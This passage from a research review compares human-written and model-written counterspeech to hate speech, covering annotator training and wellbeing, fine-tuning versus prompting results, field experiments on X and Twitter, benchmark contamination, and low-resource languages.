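The three students who corrected Multi-Target CONAN trained for two weeks. They read NGO guidelines, the operators' 880 pairs, and 100 drafts that an expert had corrected. Then they practised and discussed their corrections with an experienced operator. The DIALOCONAN students read the operators' 222 dialogues. Before each stage they corrected a small practice set, and the researchers then revised the guidelines to reflect the students' comments. Seeing an expert's corrections next to the original drafts is probably the most useful part of the training for students, because it shows them what to leave unchanged.

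Neither team measured how closely the students' decisions matched those of operators. A project that relies on students could test this by having an operator judge 100 of the same drafts, which would take about two hours at the 2020 speed.

To protect the students, both teams explained the purpose of the work and held weekly meetings where students could raise problems. For Multi-Target CONAN, students worked no more than two or three hours a day, with regular breaks, and adjusted their workload as they needed. These limits slow the work. Three students working at the limit every weekday for the project's 18 weeks would have put in 540 to 810 hours, or 8 to 12 minutes per pair they kept. The true figure is probably lower, since the students could do less, but a team shouldn't assume that people can edit drafts for several hours a day just because each draft takes a minute.

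Reviewing drafts can also expose people to more hate speech than writing responses does. In CONAN's English part, operators wrote an average of 9.5 responses to each hateful text, whereas a reviewer of drafts reads a new hateful message for every pair, including discarded pairs. In the first round of Multi-Target CONAN, students read about 2.7 drafts for every one they kept, compared with 1.4 in the best variant. Some of the drafted responses were hateful too. This exposure is a stronger argument against the strict filter from 2020 than its cost, because collecting 5,000 pairs with it would require non-expert annotators to read hateful messages about 139,000 times, usually with far less support than an NGO gives its operators.

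On the other hand, drafts can spare operators from inventing hate speech. The two people who wrote the DIALOCONAN dialogues had to play the hater as well as the counterspeaker, and despite their long experience they found "repeating over and over again the same hateful content" really frustrating. If a model writes those turns, the operator only has to correct them. Paying reviewers by the hour is fairest, because payment per accepted pair would give them nothing for reading the worst drafts and rightly discarding them.

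## What human-written responses add now that general models can write counterspeech

A general language model can now write fluent, polite counterspeech from a one-line instruction, so a corpus of human-written responses has to offer something more to justify its cost. A team can fine-tune a model on the corpus, put a few of its pairs in a prompt, or use it to test what a model writes. Most published comparisons on these uses involve small open models released between 2019 and 2025. None of the comparisons discussed here includes the strongest current models, which may have fewer of the weaknesses described below.

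### Fine-tuning and prompting with the same pairs

*Counter with Evidence!* makes the widest recent comparison, testing the same models with and without the pairs in its FactualCS dataset. In the simplest version, a model received only an instruction. In a second version it also received five pairs, and in a third it received the stored pair closest to the new message, with its evidence. The paper also fine-tuned each model on the dataset's training pairs.

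The responses were scored automatically. Category accuracy is the share of test messages for which the model named the same category of hate as the annotators, such as stereotype or conspiracy theory, and also wrote the matching kind of reply, as judged by a separate classifier. The factual score measures how far the annotators' evidence supports the claims in the response. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

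| What the model received | Category accuracy, Mistral | Category accuracy, Qwen | Factual score, Mistral | Factual score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Five pairs in the prompt | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The closest stored pair, with evidence | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on the training pairs | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning helped most on both measures, but Mistral's responses scored 0.86 for diversity and 0.88 for similarity in meaning to the stored responses with or without it.

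Much of the gain probably comes from learning the dataset's conventions. The annotators needed a pilot of 500 messages to agree on how to distinguish stereotypes from misinformation, and a model given only an instruction has no examples to learn this from. The factual score has a similar bias, because it counts a true claim as unsupported if the claim isn't in the stored evidence.

Human writing can't explain much of the gain either, because a model wrote most of the dataset's responses. People supplied the analysis of every message.

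The researchers' own system, FIRE, shows how useful that analysis can be without fine-tuning a language model. A small trained program finds stored records about the same kind of hate. One copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model analyses the message, a search tool fetches evidence if the message makes a factual claim, and another copy of the model writes the response. FIRE reached a category accuracy of 0.70 and a factual score of 0.97, better than any of the fine-tuned models. Without the stored records, these scores fell to 0.60 and 0.80. Thirty raters also preferred FIRE's responses to those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. But FIRE could search the web and Llama couldn't, and the raters did not compare either with human-written responses.

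In the Reddit experiment in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, raters liked Llama 2's replies less after fine-tuning, though they found them less artificial. The ratings probably understate the damage, because every fine-tuned version they rated sometimes wrote toxic replies, but raters saw none of these.

A difference in test conditions helps reconcile the two studies. The FactualCS models were trained and tested on the same dataset, using measures built around its labels, whereas the Reddit models were trained on one kind of exchange and tested on another. Across all versions of the Reddit models, fine-tuning on Multi-Target CONAN multiplied the odds that a reply lacked moderating language by 7.3, while fine-tuning on Qian's crowdsourced Reddit data made no significant difference. This fits the content of the corpora, since Qian's crowd workers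 mostly told people to stop, as a moderator would, while the replies in Multi-Target CONAN mostly argue with the message. Models seem to pick up the style of their training corpus, which helps only if the team wants that style.

The same study is a reason to be wary of choosing between prompting and fine-tuning by automatic scores. The researchers ranked seven versions by automatic measures and by human ratings, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was −0.05 for raters who saw only the comment and reply, and −0.43 for those who also saw the context. With only seven versions, both values could be due to chance, but neither gives a reason to trust the automatic ranking.

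### Whether the responses sound human

Song and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by measuring how easily people and a classifier could tell Llama 2's responses from human ones. The human responses came from Reddit users and Qian's crowd workers. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means perfect separation.

| How Llama 2 produced the responses | Classifier | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
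| Instruction only | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Several responses, of which a program chose one | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning towards a desired outcome | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written pairs | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The two annotators were little better than chance at spotting the fine-tuned model's responses, yet they agreed with each other 94% of the time, so they evidently shared a mistaken idea of how a machine writes. Some human responses misled them too, because crowd workers had written stock sentences such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable."

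Fine-tuning makes a model sound more like the people it learned from, but the comparison favours the fine-tuned model because some of its training pairs came from the same writers as the human responses.

In the study, the models generally did better than the crowd workers. Responses that a model wrote from an instruction alone had a median specificity of about 3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the crowd workers, and most of the fine-tuned model's scores were between 3 and 4. Even a 2023 model with no examples could match the crowd workers of 2019 for relevance, so there is little reason to buy more responses of that kind. Machine-written responses were also slightly more polite than people's on average (2.37 compared with 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 7), but the difference is statistically significant mainly because the sample was so large.

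Sounding human is not always an advantage. Song's team argue that natural replies build trust, but they also note that replies indistinguishable from human ones could be used for manipulation. For someone posting under their own name, sounding like themselves matters more. Ding and colleagues cite research in which some people hesitated to post counterspeech written entirely by AI because it lost their personal voice, while others thought AI help would ease the emotional burden. Including a few of a person's earlier replies in the prompt might capture their voice, which a general corpus can't do.

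### The CrowdCounter trial

In 2024, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on CrowdCounter. Flan-T5 and DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit conversations, have about 250 million parameters each, and the two Llama models have 7 and 8 billion. The table compares the models' responses with those written by crowd workers. The counterspeech score is a classifier's average confidence that a text is counterspeech.

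| Author of the responses | Variety in meaning | Counter-argument score | Counterspeech score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| DialoGPT | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

No model beat the workers on variety or counter-argument, though the gaps are small. The Llama models may have underperformed because the researchers had to run them in compressed form. The counterspeech score is a doubtful measure of quality, since DialoGPT and Llama 3 outscored the human responses they had learned from.

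To support their automatic measures, Saha's team had four experts rate 120 responses. The experts' ratings correlated with the counterspeech score at between 0.52 and 0.77, depending on the type of response. But the team had picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for this check, and leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample.

The models were much better at writing some types of response on request than others. GPT-4, which the team used to identify types, recognised 92% to 99% of the warnings they wrote, but only 6% to 17% of the jokes. GPT-4 may be bad at recognising this kind of humour, and the team did not test it on the workers' jokes to check.

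All four models were trained on human-written pairs, so the trial can't show what they would have written from an instruction alone. It is now mainly useful for showing how close small models could come to crowd workers' scores after training on about 2,000 pairs.

### Instructions, safety prompts and examples

A better instruction can sometimes replace examples. In *Is Safer Better?* (2024), Mistral 7B answered 227 hateful messages adapted from a white supremacist forum. Half the time it also received a short safety prompt telling it to avoid negative content and promote fairness and positivity. The researchers also varied whether the model should attack the whole message, its weakest part, its hateful part, or the negative stereotype it implied. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the responses from 1 to 5 for cogency, meaning the amount and soundness of the argument.

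| What the model attacked | Cogency with the safety prompt | Cogency without it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| The weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| The hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| The implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |

Overall, cogency was significantly lower with the safety prompt (3.04) than without it (3.38). Raters found the two sets of responses about equally suitable (polite and not hateful), and an automatic safety check scored them almost the same. With the safety prompt, the model more often used empty phrases about what "we should strive to" do. In one example, it called a racist message harmful and dehumanising at some length, whereas without the prompt it answered the message's claim about civilisation.

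The experiment tested a safety instruction, not safety training. The researchers chose this version of Mistral because it seemed to have had no such training, and it gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 dangerous requests. They suspect that safety training weakens arguments in the same way, but testing one small model from 2023 can't show whether this is true of current models. They don't recommend removing safeguards, because a model without them may write something worse when nobody is checking.

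Naming the implied stereotype raised cogency from 2.78 to 3.27 under the safety prompt, which removed most of the disadvantage. Each figure in the table is based on roughly 36 ratings, so the gain could be partly chance, but it is consistent with the FactualCS results. Two annotators had checked the stereotype before it was given to the model, and in both studies the model did better when people had worked out what the message was claiming, even though nobody had written a response for it to copy.

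The evidence on prompt examples is mixed. In their 2024 survey, Bonaldi and colleagues recommend using several, and five pairs improved category accuracy in the FactualCS test. But in preliminary trials for *Is Safer Better?*, responses with examples were almost identical to those without. Examples probably help most when a team wants something that is hard to describe, such as a house style or a particular way of answering conspiracy theories. Five of them take an operator about 40 minutes, so a team can easily try them.

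Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević, in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, found no dataset that paired conspiracy theories with expert-written counterspeech, so they gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral structured prompts based on strategies from psychological research. The models often wrote generic, repetitive or superficial responses. This suggests that detailed instructions aren't always enough, though without expert pairs the researchers couldn't test whether examples would have helped. FactualCS now includes 212 hateful conspiracy theories with mostly machine-written responses.

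### What happens after someone posts the reply

All these studies judge the text of a response. The most direct evidence on what replies do comes from a field experiment in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024). In June and July 2024, the researchers found people who had posted hate speech on X, checked each post by hand and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. One group received no reply. Two received a generic message, either appealing to empathy or warning of consequences, which the researchers picked from five prepared versions. The other two received an empathetic reply or a warning that Llama 3 70B had written for their post. The replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary users. The researchers then tracked 2,664 people for two weeks.

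| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Written by Llama 3, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Written by Llama 3, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that people who received the generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than those who received no reply. People who received Llama 3's warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the generic one. Llama 3's empathetic reply made people 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than no reply, and raised toxicity by 2.8 points compared with the generic empathetic message.

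These four effects were barely statistically significant. The researchers made 18 such comparisons, so about one significant result would be expected by chance alone. The smallest p-value was 0.022, far above the 0.003 that a strict correction for 18 tests would require. If the groups were equal in size, the difference in deletions between Llama 3's empathetic replies and no reply is about 20 people against 38. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that machine-written replies reduce hate speech, and weaker reason to think they increase it.

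It also can't show that people write better counterspeech than models. The generic messages were human-written, but they were also short, fixed and unrelated to the details of the post, and any of those differences could explain the result. Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them, but they didn't ask the recipients. A fair test would compare replies that an operator and a model had each written for the same post, and no field experiment seems to have done this. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that some studies have found machine-written counterspeech less persuasive than human-written counterspeech, but being persuasive in a survey is not the same as changing what people post.

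A field trial in Poland had a more encouraging result, measured by engagement with hateful posts. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023, *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*) posted 753 machine-written responses under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Engagement with the tweets fell, by more than 20% for those with at least ten views. The two results are compatible, since a reply could make a hateful post less attractive to onlookers and still irritate its author. Podolak's team tested only machine-written responses, so human-written ones might have done as well or better.

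The evidence that human counterspeech works is no firmer. In *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, Garland, Young and colleagues (2020) again found signs that organised counterspeech may help on German Twitter, but they made no causal claim. Earlier field experiments with prepared messages found reductions in hate speech. Bär and colleagues failed to replicate most of those results, and they think this is because X has since become more hostile. In their 2023 review, Chung and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the speaker, the target, the type of response and how researchers measure success.

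### Whether conformity and variety predict success

Neither conformity to NGO guidelines nor variety predicted success in Bär's experiment, though these are the usual reasons for preferring expert-written data. The most effective replies were warnings with only five stock wordings, a type of reply that CONAN's operators hardly ever used. The empathetic replies were closer to the tone that NGO guidelines recommend, but people who received them deleted fewer posts than people who received no reply.

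Both qualities can still matter. Each person in the experiment received only one reply, so nobody could tire of the repetition. That could happen when an operator answers the same community every day, or when a platform's users see the same reply under hundreds of posts. Variety also matters in training data, whatever its effect on readers, because a model reproduces the patterns in its corpus, as the 2020 GPT-2 trial showed.

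Ratings from the Reddit experiment give conformity some support. Raters judged counterspeech whose main emotion was anger significantly less persuasive than the rest, which agrees with the advice to stay calm. But cheerful replies also did poorly, and the raters were guessing how someone else would react. Avoiding harm is a stronger practical reason for conformity, because a reply that spreads prejudice or states a falsehood can hurt the group it defends, whether or not the poster changes.

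Until someone tests these qualities directly, a team shouldn't present a high conformity or variety score as evidence that its data will reduce hate speech. A randomised trial could vary one quality at a time, for example by sending some recipients factual replies with sources and others the same replies without the sources.

### Old datasets as tests

Researchers also use human-written responses as the standard for scoring models, and most of that scoring relies on a few old collections. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, a review based on a March 2025 search of a computer science bibliography, covers 74 studies. Its figures on reuse imply that about a third of them depend on CONAN or its successors.

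Some counterspeech datasets take their hateful messages from earlier ones, which is easy to miss. IntentCONAN, which labels responses by purpose, took its messages from Multi-Target CONAN. ML-MTCONAN-KN took its messages from the evidence-based set that Chung and colleagues published in 2021. The reviewers had trouble working out whether studies had used the same dataset, because researchers called it by different names. A model that does well on several of these collections may have been tested on much the same messages each time.

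CONAN dates from 2019 and Multi-Target CONAN from 2021, so they can test whether a model answers a familiar claim about Muslims or migrants, but not whether it understands newer slang or recent events.

The reviewers also warn that companies may have trained their models on these public datasets. A model that had memorised the pairs could reproduce a stored response and score highly without being able to answer an unfamiliar message. The reviewers call this speculation that needs further research, and they give no example of a model that did it. But the small network that repeated CONAN's responses in 2021 shows how much memorising can raise a score based on shared wording. A team can test for memorising by giving a model the first half of a stored response and checking whether it completes the rest word for word, though a model may have learned from a dataset without being able to recite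 it. The team can also compare the ratings of the model's responses to old messages with those of its responses to newly written messages of similar difficulty.

Repeated use can also produce a ceiling effect, in which scores stop rising although models may still be improving. If most models already give acceptable answers to a set of short, familiar messages, the test can't distinguish good models from excellent ones.

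New human-written responses are probably more useful for testing models than for training them, and a test doesn't need many. If an operator answered 200 recent messages, other operators could choose between each human response and a model's without knowing which was which. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on the preference is about seven percentage points, small enough to detect a clear advantage for either side. Because the operators would pick the response they prefer, a model would not be penalized for wording its reply differently from the human's.

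The team should keep the test private until it has finished, because a published test can become training data for later models. If it uses a commercial model, it should check whether the company may train on what users send.

### Languages with little data

Human writing is probably most valuable for training in languages where little counterspeech exists and models are weaker, because more English responses can't always replace responses in the language itself. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* describes work on Bengali and Hindi in which models trained on one language did better than models trained across languages. In the CONAN-EUS experiments, data in other languages likewise worsened results for Basque.

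Translation is the usual compromise. The same survey describes researchers who machine-translated responses into Hindi and had people check the grammar and cultural fit. Bonaldi and colleagues' survey describes Italian and Spanish models trained partly or wholly on machine-translated examples. This is a sensible start for languages that translation software handles well, but the translated responses still use arguments and facts from the country where the original writers lived.

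In a 2025 shared task, teams competed to generate counterspeech in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish using ML-MTCONAN-KN. A common test like this is especially useful for smaller languages, because researchers can check a model's quality directly instead of assuming it from results in English.

How much a team should write from scratch depends on how well machines handle the language. In CATCH-ME, correcting machine translations saved experts a lot of time in Italian but little in Maltese. For a language like Maltese, writing original responses would take only a little longer than correcting translations, and the writers could answer the hate speech people encounter in their own country.
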